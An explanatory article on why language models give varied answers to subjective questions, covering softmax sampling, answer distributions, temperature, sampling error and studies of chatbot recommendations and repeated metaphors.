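# Why language models give varied answers to subjective questions

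## How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a computer program that takes some text and computes how probable each possible next word is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on language models and build their replies from a long series of these predictions. A model can give different answers when asked the same question repeatedly. In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) asked a small Google model, gemini-3.1-flash-lite, for the best music album ever. They asked 50 times in identical words and told the model to give only the band and the title. Forty-five answers named Pink Floyd's *The Dark Side of the Moon* and five named the Beatles' *Abbey Road*.

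### Questions without an agreed answer

A subjective question is a question of taste, value or contested opinion that has no agreed correct answer. Suppose a model is asked ten times when George Eliot died, and it answers 1880 six times and 1881 four times. The four answers of 1881 are errors, because she died in 1880. If the model is instead asked to name the greatest novel and picks *Middlemarch* six times and *Ulysses* four times, neither answer can be marked as an error in the same way, because readers and critics have never agreed on which novel is the greatest.

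Garcia-Lorite and Merino compared the two situations. In a second experiment, they described a borrower with an income of €60,000 and yearly debt payments of €24,000, and gave a rule that payments of 30 to 50 per cent of income mean medium risk. The payments are 40 per cent of income, so "medium" is correct, and each "high" from the model was a mistake that a lender could put a cost on. They had no answer key for the albums, so they could only describe how the answers were distributed.

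The definition still allows for bad answers. *Hamlet* is a poor answer to a question about novels because it is a play, and a title that nobody ever wrote is a worse one. But disagreement between runs doesn't prove an error here, as it would for the year of someone's death, because two different novels can both be defensible. An answer that stays the same across runs can also be wrong. *Ask Again* (Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer, 2026) includes both cautions about its own measurements.

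Their study also gives some idea of how much more answers to subjective questions vary. The researchers sent 200 prompts, 50 times each for two countries, to the public websites of ChatGPT, Gemini and the search service Perplexity, and collected 60,000 responses. Two responses to the same prompt put a different item first 32 per cent of the time. After the researchers adjusted for other features of the prompts, lists for objective prompts were more alike than lists for subjective prompts, by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the boundary between subjective and objective prompts seems blurred, because the researchers used four language models to sort the prompts and the agreement among those models only just met the study's minimum. The websites also search the web and may route requests in different ways, so the figures describe whole products and cannot isolate the model's part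 in the variation.

*Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) reports a similar result from a smaller test, in which a DeepSeek model answered the same list of questions about one research paper eight times. The average similarity of its answers was 0.92 for factual questions but only 0.55 for questions that asked for a justification. Part of that gap may come from differences in phrasing, because the measure compares texts and a long explanation can be reworded in more ways than a publication reference can.

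A language model can vary its answers even when a question has a right answer, and can repeat the same answer when a question is subjective. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) found that two samples from the model Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6 per cent of the time on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) describes 100 pairings of an opinion-survey question with a persona, a character that the model had to write as. In 57 of these pairings, the model gave the same answer in all 50 calls.

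### One step of generation

A language model produces its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model takes the question, any instructions that the product adds, and the answer so far, and converts this text into a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A logit is a raw score, positive or negative, and a higher logit makes its token more likely to come next. The scores depend on the context as well as on how common a word is. *The temperature parameter* (2026), a University of New Mexico teaching page, gives the example of "She sells sea", after which "the" is improbable even though it is very common in English.

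Raw scores are not yet probabilities. A function named softmax converts them:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, $p_i$ is its probability, and the sum in the denominator runs over every token in the vocabulary. The exponential makes each term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1.

In this simplified example, the text so far ends with "The greatest novel ever written is", and the vocabulary holds only three tokens, each a complete title. Real titles often take more than one token. The logits are invented.

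| Next token | Logit $z$ | $e^z$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Middlemarch* | 2.0 | 7.39 | 7.39 / 12.28 ≈ 60% |
| *Ulysses* | 1.3 | 3.67 | 3.67 / 12.28 ≈ 30% |
| *Beloved* | 0.2 | 1.22 | 1.22 / 12.28 ≈ 10% |

Only the gaps between logits matter. Adding 5 to all three would multiply every exponential by the same factor and leave the percentages where they are. The gap of 0.7 between the first two titles makes *Middlemarch* about twice as probable as *Ulysses*, since $e^{0.7}$ is roughly 2, and the gap of 1.1 below that makes *Ulysses* three times as probable as *Beloved*. Plain softmax also never gives any token a probability of exactly zero, so in a real vocabulary a long tail of unlikely tokens shares a little of the total. (Most systems can rescale the logits first, by a setting called temperature; the formula above corresponds to a temperature of 1.)

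The program then selects the next token by generating a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.60 selects *Middlemarch*, a number from 0.60 to 0.90 selects *Ulysses*, and a higher number selects *Beloved*. The same probabilities can therefore produce different novels: 0.42 selects *Middlemarch*, while 0.73 selects *Ulysses*. The program adds the selected token to the text and repeats the process with the longer text until it selects a special token that marks the end of the answer.

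In principle, the calculation before the draw gives the same result every time for the same text, and chance enters only with the random number. Once *Ulysses* has been drawn, the model calculates every later step from text that includes it, so the likely continuations concern James Joyce and the novel's day in Dublin. The model can therefore produce a confident paragraph praising *Ulysses* even though the same draw would produce *Middlemarch* six times in ten.

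### Token probabilities, answers and what the user sees

People often speak loosely of "the probability that the model says *Middlemarch*". The phrase can refer to the next-token probabilities, which cover every token in the vocabulary at a single step. It can also refer to the answer distribution, which is the probability of each distinct answer to a prompt, with all wordings of the same answer added together.

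The two coincide in the example above only because each answer is one token long. A reply might instead open with "*Middlemarch*, by George Eliot" or with "Many critics would choose *Middlemarch*". These replies start with different tokens but give the same answer, so both count towards the share of *Middlemarch*. A reply that starts with "Many" could also go on to name any other novel.

Counting differently worded replies as different answers can greatly overstate how much a model's opinions vary. In one variant of the album experiment, Garcia-Lorite and Merino asked for a reply of 20 words. At the lowest temperature they tried, 50 runs produced 23 different texts, but the album was always *The Dark Side of the Moon*. Another variant also told the model that the user loved music and asked for a reason. At a higher temperature, 50 runs of that variant produced 50 different texts but only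 five albums.

Merging replies takes judgement, so an answer distribution always depends on a decision about which replies count as the same answer, even when the question has a correct answer. The New Mexico page shows three low-temperature replies to a request for one unconventional cat name: "Sir Whiskerflame von Purrington", "How about Sir Whiskerflame?" and "How about Sir Whiskerflame von Purrington?" These contain one name or two, depending on whether the short form counts as the same as the long one. The borrower experiment had a similar problem. Some replies opened with "high risk" and then corrected themselves to "medium" a few lines later. For one of the prompts, the model made errors when judged by its first label but was 100 per cent correct when judged by the whole reply.

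A user sees one answer, the result of one series of draws, but not the next-token probabilities or the answer distribution. An ordinary reply does not show whether the model would give that answer 95 per cent of the time or 15. With the illustrative 60/30/10 split, two separate runs name the same novel with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46, so they differ slightly more often than not. Someone who asks once and gets *Beloved* cannot tell that it was the least likely of the three.

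Asking a model the same question repeatedly and counting the answers gives an estimate of its answer distribution. If an answer turns up $n$ times in $N$ runs, its estimated share is $n/N$; the 90 per cent for *The Dark Side of the Moon* is 45 out of 50. Such estimates are rough, because an answer with a true share of 1 per cent has about a 60 per cent chance of never appearing in 50 runs. When Garcia-Lorite and Merino raised the number of runs from 50 to 300 at their highest temperature, a version of the album question that began with the user's dislike of *The Dark Side of the Moon* produced eleven albums instead of seven, though the plain question still produced just two.

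Even the most probable answer can be hard to identify. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues looked at prompts where the two items that most often came first were within ten percentage points of each other. Eight runs identified the true leader only about half the time, and 25 runs about 60 per cent of the time. When one item led by 40 points or more, eight runs were nearly always enough.

### Separate runs share no memory

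When separate runs of a model give different answers to the same question, the model is not changing its mind, because each run is independent. *Conversation state*, a page of OpenAI's developer documentation, describes each text-generation request as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that a developer sends the full history of a conversation with every request. A run that produces *Ulysses* has no access to an earlier run that produced *Middlemarch*, so it cannot be revising that answer. Both runs start from the same text, and their answers differ because of random sampling.

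Within a single conversation, however, the earlier turns are part of the text. If a user asks twice for the greatest novel, the model calculates its second answer from text that includes the first. Both companies also offer services that store a conversation so the developer doesn't have to resend it, but the stored turns still count as input.

Consumer products can also carry material from one conversation to another. OpenAI says ChatGPT may draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. An April 2025 update allowed it to use earlier chats beyond a list of saved notes. If a user with these features switched on asks the same question about novels on Monday and Friday, the model may therefore receive two different texts. Researchers try to prevent this. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues collected their responses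 without logging in. Garcia-Lorite and Merino opened a new connection with no previous context for each run, though they concede that nobody outside the company can verify that runs of a closed model are fully independent.

### Base models, assistants and a measure of difference

Base models and assistants both produce text through the same cycle of logits, softmax and draw. A base model is trained only to predict text. It treats the question about the greatest novel as the beginning of a document, and the continuation may be an answer, but it may also be a second quiz question or an argument between members of a book forum. Post-training turns a base model into an assistant, which normally answers the question, by training it further on example answers and rewards. One part of post-training is instruction tuning, which uses instructions paired with suitable replies. The familiar chatbots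 all run on post-trained models. Post-training keeps the cycle the same but changes the logits, which changes the answer distribution.

Comparing a base model with an assistant, or one wording of a question with another, takes a number for how far two answer distributions lie apart. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between them:

$$D(p, q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

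The total variation distance between two distributions is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. Suppose a base model divides its answers 60/30/10 among *Middlemarch*, *Ulysses* and *Beloved*, and that after post-training the split is 90/10/0. The differences are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to 0.6, and the distance is half of that, 0.3. This means that 30 per cent of the probability has moved from some answers to others. The sum is halved because it counts moved probability twice, once as a loss for one title and once as a gain for another.

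In the album experiment, when Garcia-Lorite and Merino told the model beforehand that the user was American, the split between *The Dark Side of the Moon* and *Abbey Road* went from 90/10 to 36/64, a distance of 0.54. Small distances need more care because chance alone can produce them. Two samples of 50 runs from the same 90/10 distribution would differ by about 0.05 on average.

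## How word-by-word draws add up to different answers

### The probability of a whole answer

A reply is a series of draws, and the chain rule gives its probability: multiply together the probability of every token in it. For a prompt $x$ and a reply made of the tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$,

$$P(y_1, \dots, y_T \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x)\; P(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots P(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

The vertical bar means "given". Each factor is an ordinary next-token probability.

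Suppose a model answers the question about the greatest novel with "Many critics would choose *Middlemarch*", and each word is one token. Let the invented probabilities be 0.40 for "Many", 0.50 for "critics" after it, and 0.80, 0.75 and 0.90 for the remaining words. The probability of the whole sentence is their product, 0.108, so this exact sentence turns up in only about one reply in nine, even though none of the five draws was unlikely.

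The product shrinks quickly as replies grow. If a reply has 100 tokens and each had a probability of 0.9, the exact text has a probability of $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000. Two long replies to the same question will therefore almost never match word for word, however strongly the model favours one opinion. That is why, in one version of the album experiment, every text could differ while only a few albums came up. (Research papers often report log probabilities. These are the logarithms of the same numbers, which a computer can add up instead of multiplying many tiny fractions.)

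### How an early token commits the rest

Some draws matter much more than others. If the model had drawn "readers" instead of "critics", probably only the wording would have changed, but drawing a different title at the end would have changed the answer.

In the answer to a yes-or-no question, the important draw usually comes at the start. Suppose the question is whether *Ulysses* is the greatest novel ever written, and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.55 and "No" a probability of 0.45 (again invented). In most writing, reasons in favour follow a favourable verdict, so after drawing "Yes" the model is likely to continue with praise for Joyce's language and his influence on later novelists. After "No", it is likely to continue with how hard the book is to read, or with the case for Tolstoy.

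In each reply, the model stated its conclusion first and then wrote reasons that fit it, even though the reply reads as if a critic had weighed the book before deciding. The considerations in those reasons may also have influenced the calculation that made "Yes" likely, but the written sentences could not have, because they did not exist yet. The replies differ because of a nearly even split at one token, though a reader who sees both might think the model has two elaborate and opposed opinions about *Ulysses*.

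Later tokens can still overturn an early one. Suppose 98 per cent of the replies that start with "Yes" stay favourable, and 3 per cent of those that start with "No" become favourable. The favourable share is then 0.55 × 0.98 + 0.45 × 0.03, which is still about 0.55. Some replies in the borrower experiment did reverse in this way. A model can also delay the choice by listing several novels without picking one. If the prompt asks for reasons before the verdict, the important draw comes late and depends on which reasons the model has already produced.

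### Reasoning before the answer

Many current assistants write a chain of reasoning before they begin the reply. The product may hide this text or show only a summary of it. Its tokens are draws like any others, so two runs can reason differently and arrive at different answers. The probability of an answer $a$ is a sum over every possible chain $r$:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, r)$$

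In words, take the probability of the answer after each chain, weight it by how likely that chain is, and add up the results.

Suppose half of the chains compare novels by the depth of their characters. After such a chain, the model names *Middlemarch* 90 per cent of the time, *Ulysses* 10 per cent, and *Beloved* almost never. The other half compare novels by how much they changed the form, and after those the model names *Middlemarch* 30 per cent of the time, *Ulysses* 50 per cent, and *Beloved* 20 per cent. The overall probability of *Middlemarch* is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60. The same calculation gives 0.30 for *Ulysses* and 0.10 for *Beloved*. This is the 60/30/10 split of the earlier example, although neither kind of chain produces it alone.

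Variation can therefore enter before the first visible word. In an extreme case, every reasoning chain ends with a chosen title, which the model then repeats with a probability of 99 per cent. Anyone who looked only at that last step would think the model had a firm favourite, even though another run could reach 99 per cent for a different book.

Nobody can compute the sum directly because there are far too many possible chains. Researchers can instead estimate it by running the model many times and counting the answers. If they can see the token probabilities, they can also average each answer's probability over the sampled chains, which gives a less noisy estimate.

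### Adding up the wordings

Even without a chain of reasoning, a model can reach the same answer by several routes. The table below uses invented numbers for a reply that opens either with a novel's title or with "Many", as in "Many critics would choose". Each row shows how the probability of one opening divides among the novels the reply goes on to name.

| First token | Probability | *Middlemarch* | *Ulysses* | *Beloved* |
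|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ulysses* | 0.28 | 0 | 0.28 | 0 |
| *Middlemarch* | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| *Beloved* | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| "Many" | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

*Middlemarch* is the most likely answer by a wide margin, but a researcher who compares only the three titles as first tokens will find *Ulysses* ahead by 28 per cent to 24. The comparison misses most of *Middlemarch*'s probability, which comes from replies that start with "Many". Researchers call this surface form competition. An answer's probability is divided among its wordings, so an answer with many natural wordings can appear less likely than one with a single wording.

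The same problem affects measures of how spread out the answers are. A common measure is entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is 0 when one answer has all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads across answers. Semantic entropy is the entropy of groups of replies that share a meaning. To estimate it, a researcher samples several replies, groups those that imply each other, and calculates the entropy across the groups. A second language model often compares the replies.

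The 60/30/10 split has an entropy of about 0.90. Raising $e$ to that power gives an effective number of answers of 2.5, so the split is as varied as 2.5 equally common answers would be. If the model can word each of the three answers in ten equally likely ways, counting every text as a separate answer raises the effective number to about 25, even though the model's choice among novels is no more varied.

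Answers with different wording can express the same opinion, but a small change in wording can also reverse the meaning, as with "arguably the greatest" and "hardly the greatest." How to group answers also depends on what the researcher wants to know. Suppose two replies call *Middlemarch* the greatest novel, one for its moral insight and the other for its picture of a provincial town. A researcher studying which novel the model picks would group them together, but one studying its reasons would not.

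### Reading probabilities or counting runs

Researchers can estimate an answer distribution in two main ways. They can read the token probabilities, if the developer makes them available, or run the model repeatedly and count the answers. Reading the probabilities takes one calculation, doesn't depend on chance, and picks up even an answer with a 1 per cent probability, but it covers only one token at a time.

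To get round that weakness, researchers often turned subjective questions into multiple-choice ones. They labelled the possible opinions A, B, C and so on, and took the model's answer to be the letter with the highest probability of being its first token. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested how well that letter matched the answer in the model's full reply. They used 414 questions about public issues from Pew Research Center surveys, and asked each one ten times with the options in a different order. They tested six assistants, made up of three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and three models from the French company Mistral.

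The two often disagreed. The mismatch was 66.2 per cent for the smallest Llama 2 model and fell as the models got bigger, to 13.3 per cent for the largest. Random draws cannot explain the mismatch, because the models always took the most probable token in the main test.

As the table above explains, an assistant may start with "Sure" or decline to discuss a sensitive issue, which leaves only part of the first-token probability for the answer letters. Their ranking is then a poor guide to the text that follows. Refusals caused many of the mismatches (the smallest Llama 2 model refused 51.4 per cent of the time), but a considerable share had nothing to do with refusals.

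Telling the model to start with a letter usually reduced the mismatch without removing it. Showing it an example of the right format created another problem, because part of what looked like the model's opinion was a letter copied from the example. When the example ended in "Answer: C", the first-token method picked C for the largest Llama 2 about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent under the strictest instruction with no example. The written answers were spread more evenly over the options.

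Wang and colleagues also found that, for five of the six models, written answers changed less than first-token answers when the order of the options changed. For the smallest Llama 2 under the loosest instruction, the entropy over ten orderings was 0.41 for written answers and 1.19 for first tokens. This model often refused to answer, and refusing the same question all ten times also gives a low entropy, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that its written opinions were steadier.

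All six models are more than two years old, and the larger ones already did better, so the exact rates are not a reliable guide to today's assistants. But a first-token reading can go wrong in a model of any age whenever a reply may begin with something other than the answer, and if an assistant reasons before answering, the reading leaves out that reasoning. Calculating the probability of each option's full text instead of its letter would avoid the problem with letters, but it would still miss replies that express the same opinion in other words.

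Counting written answers avoids these difficulties, but it requires classifying each reply. Wang and colleagues first tried simple text matching, which classified only 55 per cent of the replies correctly. They then labelled 2,070 replies by hand and used most of them to train a classifier, which was right on 99 per cent of replies it had not seen. A poor classifier can create apparent variation or hide real variation, regardless of how the replies were sampled.

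### How many runs a count needs

A count also carries sampling error. If an answer has a true share of $p$ and a researcher makes $N$ independent runs, the standard error of the estimate is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

About two estimates in three fall within one standard error of the true share. If the true share for *Middlemarch* is 60 per cent, the standard error with five runs is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / 5}$, or 22 percentage points. The chance that $N$ runs all miss an answer with true share $p$ is $(1-p)^N$. If the true share for *Beloved* is 10 per cent, the chance that five runs all miss it is $0.9^5$, or 59 per cent.

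| Runs | Standard error for a 60% answer | Chance of missing a 10% answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22 points | 59% |
| 20 | 11 points | 12% |
| 50 | 7 points | 0.5% |
| 100 | 5 points | under 0.01% |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs. With only five runs, *Middlemarch* would fail to lead outright in almost a third of samples, even though its true share is twice that of *Ulysses*. Someone who asks a chatbot the same question five times and gets four matching answers has some evidence of which answer is most common, but can't tell whether the chatbot gives it closer to 60 or 95 per cent of the time.

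These formulas assume that every run starts from the same text and uses the same model. If half of the runs come from users with saved memories, or if the company updates the model halfway through, the count mixes several answer distributions. Adding runs makes the estimate of the mixture more precise but cannot separate the distributions in it.

### Asking for the same recommendations again and again

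Ordinary users encounter that mixture, and a study of product recommendations deliberately measured it. Rand Fishkin of SparkToro, which sells audience research software, ran the study with Patrick O'Donnell of Gumshoe.ai, a startup that sells tools for tracking how often AI products mention a brand. In SparkToro's *Office Hours* (2026), Fishkin describes how about 600 volunteers pasted identical prompts into AI products and sent back the answers. The prompts asked for recommendations of things such as chef's knives, cancer hospitals and science fiction novels.

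Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* describes a study that ran each of 12 prompts 60 to 100 times on ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search in November and December 2025, for a total of 2,961 runs. ChatGPT and Google each had less than a 1 in 100 chance of returning the same list of brands twice. The chance of the same list in the same order was below 1 in 1,000. Claude was slightly more likely to repeat a list and less likely to repeat its order.

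A list is hard to repeat exactly because every item has to match, so a low repeat rate does not mean that the answers are almost entirely inconsistent. Suppose ten brands each have a 70 per cent chance of appearing, independently of one another. The probability that two runs agree about any one brand (both include it or both leave it out) is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. The probability that they agree about all ten is 0.58¹⁰, or about 0.4 per cent. The numbers are invented and real brands are not independent, but the example shows that lists can almost never repeat even when every brand appears in a large and stable share of runs.

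The study's data show a similar pattern. The three brands that each AI product named most often for a prompt appeared, on average, in 64 per cent of answers from ChatGPT, 68 per cent from Google and 73 per cent from Claude. ChatGPT named City of Hope, a cancer hospital in California, in 69 of 71 answers. When volunteers wrote their own requests for headphones, in very different words, Bose, Sony, Sennheiser and Apple still appeared in 55 to 77 per cent of 994 answers.

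How much the answers varied depended more on the subject than on the AI product. Amazon and Google came up almost every time for cloud computing. Greater Los Angeles has only eleven places to buy a Volvo, and the AI products named nine of them. The request for science fiction novels, which was the closest to a question of taste, brought up more than 200 titles. That number is partly due to the size of the field and the very long lists from Google's AI product, so it doesn't measure how much taste alone contributes.

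A single list is a poor guide to a model's usual order, but the order isn't entirely random. Fishkin's conclusion that it is random and that marketers should ignore it goes further than the data. City of Hope came first in about a third of the answers that named it, whereas in a randomly ordered list of six hospitals each would come first one time in six. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found the same item at the top in 68 per cent of pairs.

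The answers could also have varied for reasons other than random draws. The researchers wanted volunteers to use their own accounts and usual settings to reflect real use, so memories, locations, subscription plans, model versions and retrieved web pages could differ from person to person. The researchers also had to decide which names meant the same thing. For instance, they treated "Victorinox Pro" and "Victorinox Fibrox Pro" as one knife. For most of the analysis, they counted brands instead of product models.

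The researchers had commercial interests. Gumshoe benefits if brand tracking works, and SparkToro launched a feature for finding AI prompt topics the night before Fishkin presented the results. Fishkin disclosed the partnership and said he had expected to find tracking worthless. The team published its data, but no outside reviewers had checked the report when Search Engine Journal covered it.

A follow-up in Search Engine Land used 1,200 ChatGPT requests, each in a new conversation so that earlier messages could not affect the answer. Each request came from a different internet address to imitate a different user, though an address can still suggest a location. Sets of 100 answers to the same prompt still named 44 brands on average, and one set named 95.

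### The same ideas in different words

A shopping list can look more varied than the preferences behind it. This gap is larger in creative writing, because a model can rephrase one idea in countless ways. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) looked for recurring ideas. They collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots and compared the replies within one model and across different models.

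Their best-known example is the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time", which they ran 50 times on each of 25 models. The original text reported that the 1,250 replies formed two main clusters, around "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". A revised version from October 2026 calls the weaver cluster secondary.

To compare replies at this scale, Jiang and colleagues used a program that turns each text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts about similar things get similar embeddings. Cosine similarity measures how close two embeddings are, and a value of 1 means they point in the same direction. The researchers also took the 50 most similar replies to each prompt and counted how many models had produced them. The average was about eight, whereas all 50 would have come from one model if every model had its own style and ideas. From this they concluded that models repeat themselves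 and resemble one another, an effect they named the Artificial Hivemind.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues challenged the clusters, the baseline and the proposed remedy in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026). They collected 9,000 new metaphors on twelve topics, including time, from 15 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models, and reanalysed 2,150 replies about time from 43 of the original study's models.

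Their main statistical method divided the new replies into 22 to 41 clusters per topic, and two other methods also typically found more than two, so there was no sign of a neat pair. But these methods work on embeddings, and a cluster of similar texts is not the same as an idea. So they also had a language model read the 750 new replies about time and record what each compared time to.

The river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the replies, followed by a sculptor in 18.4 per cent, a pickpocket in 16.4 per cent and a weaver in 13.6 per cent. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because 132 replies gave several metaphors. Among the 617 replies that gave only one, the river's share rose to 85.1 per cent and the effective number of metaphors was only 1.86. In the original study's replies, the river was even more common, at 90.2 per cent, and weaving appeared in 3.3 per cent.

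This corrects the description of the clusters, but the models' answers still varied little. Although the replies included hundreds of different texts, at least four-fifths gave the same answer, and the rest were spread across many rare ones. Time was among the least varied of the twelve topics on most measures of similarity, so models may repeat themselves less on other topics.

The baseline dispute is about what counts as high similarity. The original study treated 0.8 as a sign of convergence and compared it with replies to unrelated prompts, which typically score about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues object that replies to the same prompt will always score higher than that, because they share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary. They therefore measured pairs of replies that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these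 pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of them passed 0.8.

An effect remains after this correction. In the original study, 61 per cent of pairs had a similarity above 0.8 even with a sampling method intended to increase variety, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also reproduced the original finding that a single model repeats itself, with an average similarity of 0.805 in the newer models they tested. They accept that the replies resemble one another more than the prompt alone requires, but dispute how much more.

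If a model's identity made no difference to its replies, 50 random replies would come from about 22 of the 25 models. The actual count of eight is between that and the one model we would expect if each model had a completely separate style. Nobody has established what the count would be for 25 independent writers.

The two studies also don't show how varied people's answers would be. People have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus, and human writers might often choose that comparison too. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid volunteers but left out the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Without a human comparison, the river's dominance could mean that models narrow the range of human expression or that they reproduce it fairly faithfully. Jiang and colleagues leave open whether the repetition comes from the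 training text, post-training or something else.

According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the original study concluded that developers would have to change how they train models to make answers more varied, because min-p, the sampling method it tried, left most of the similarity in place. But one sampling method's failure does not show that others would fail too. Min-p may also have been a poor test, because an earlier reanalysis led by Schaeffer found no gain in variety in its inventors' own data.

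Schaeffer and colleagues then reworded the request in five ways. One version asked for an original metaphor without clichés, and another told the model to write as a poet known for startling images. A third told it to work out what most language models would write and choose something else. Each of the five rewordings usually increased the spread of the embeddings.

The effect on ideas was less clear. Among replies that the labelling model could classify, the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 under the most effective rewordings. But the share of replies it could not classify rose from 20 per cent to around 40. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which chance could explain. So the prompts seem to have reduced the use of the most common idea more than they added new ones. The researchers did not test whether the resulting metaphors were any good.

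## What temperature and other sampling settings do

The program that runs a language model can adjust the next-token probabilities before it draws a token. Its main control is temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens those probabilities. The program divides every logit by the temperature $T$ and then applies softmax as usual:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities as they are. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between logits, which favours the tokens that were already likely. A temperature above 1 narrows the gaps, which makes unlikely tokens more probable.

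The effect is easiest to see in the odds between two tokens. The denominator is the same for both, so it cancels:

$$\frac{p_i(T)}{p_j(T)} = e^{(z_i - z_j)/T} = \left(\frac{p_i(1)}{p_j(1)}\right)^{1/T}$$

Sampling at temperature $T$ therefore raises the odds to the power $1/T$. In the invented 60/30/10 example, *Middlemarch* has odds of 2 to 1 over *Ulysses*. At a temperature of 0.5, the exponent is 2 and the odds become 4 to 1. At a temperature of 2, the exponent is one half and the odds fall to about 1.4 to 1.

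The new percentages are calculated by raising each probability to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is the temperature, and dividing each result by the sum of the results. At a temperature of 0.5 the power is 2, so probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. These add up to 0.46, so *Middlemarch* gets 0.36 / 0.46, or 78 per cent.

| Temperature | *Middlemarch* | *Ulysses* | *Beloved* | Effective number of answers |
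|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 0.1% | under 0.001% | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% | 1.8 |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 2.5 |
| 2 | 47% | 33% | 19% | 2.8 |
| 10 | 36% | 34% | 30% | 3.0 |

Dividing by a temperature of zero is impossible, so programs treat that setting as an instruction to take the most probable token every time. This is called greedy decoding, and it uses no random numbers.

At the other extreme, very high temperatures push all tokens towards equal probability. This does no harm if the only options are three good novels, but a real vocabulary can hold 100,000 tokens, and nearly all of them make no sense at a given point. Suppose one sensible token has a probability of 90 per cent and 100,000 others share the remaining 10 per cent equally. (These numbers are invented, and real models spread the remainder less evenly.) At a temperature of 1.5, the sensible token's probability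 drops to about 9 per cent. At 2, it drops below 1 per cent, and the reply soon turns into gibberish.

### How temperature can change the leading answer

Temperature divides all the logits by the same positive number, which cannot change their order. If *Middlemarch* is the most probable next token at one temperature, it remains so at all others.

Changing the temperature can, however, change the ranking of whole answers, because most answers take several tokens. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, the reply to the question about the greatest novel starts with either "Middlemarch", with a probability of 0.40, or "The", with a probability of 0.60. After "The", the model continues with "Great Gatsby" with a probability of 0.5, "Brothers Karamazov" with 0.3, or "Trial" with 0.2, each treated here as one token. *The Great Gatsby* then has a probability of 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.30, so *Middlemarch*,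 at 0.40, is the most likely answer.

At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares the probabilities at each step and rescales them to sum to 1. "The" rises from 0.60 to 0.36 / 0.52, or 0.69, and "Great Gatsby" after it rises from 0.5 to 0.25 / 0.38, or 0.66. Multiplying these gives *The Great Gatsby* a probability of 0.46. *Middlemarch* falls from 0.40 to 0.16 / 0.52, or 0.31, and is no longer the most likely answer.

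| Answer | Greedy decoding | $T$ = 0.5 | $T$ = 1 | $T$ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Middlemarch* | 0% | 31% | 40% | 45% |
| *The Great Gatsby* | 100% | 46% | 30% | 23% |
| *The Brothers Karamazov* | 0% | 16% | 18% | 18% |
| *The Trial* | 0% | 7% | 12% | 14% |

Below a temperature of about 0.71, *The Great Gatsby* replaces *Middlemarch* as the most likely answer. Three of the novels have titles that start with "The", so their probabilities are combined at the first step. Together they are more likely than *Middlemarch*, although none of them is on its own. Lowering the temperature makes "The" more likely at the first step, and then favors the most likely of the three novels at the next. Greedy decoding always picks "The" and then "Great Gatsby", so it always answers *The Great Gatsby*, which the same model gives less than a third of the time at a temperature of 1.

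If the program could sharpen the probabilities of whole answers, *Middlemarch* would remain the most likely answer. Squaring the four answer probabilities at $T$ = 1 and rescaling them gives *Middlemarch* 54 per cent and *The Great Gatsby* 30. But the program would have to compute the probability of every possible reply, which isn't feasible for replies longer than a few words.

For the same reason, the answer distribution at one temperature does not determine the distribution at another. The 60/30/10 split in an earlier table came partly from replies that named a novel at once and partly from replies that opened with "Many". Applying a temperature of 0.5 to each step of those replies changes the split to 72/26/2. If each title were a single token, the same temperature would change 60/30/10 to 78/20/2.

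Reasoning before the answer can make greedy decoding even less representative. In the earlier example, the model favoured *Ulysses* after comparing novels by their form and *Middlemarch* after comparing them by their characters. Suppose one early token decides which comparison the model makes, with a probability of 51 per cent for form and 49 per cent for characters. At a temperature of 1, the model still answers *Middlemarch* in 59 per cent of runs. Under greedy decoding, it always compares by form and then names *Ulysses*. A researcher who runs a model once at temperature zero and reports the result as the model's favourite novel may therefore report an answer that most runs at a temperature of 1 would not give.

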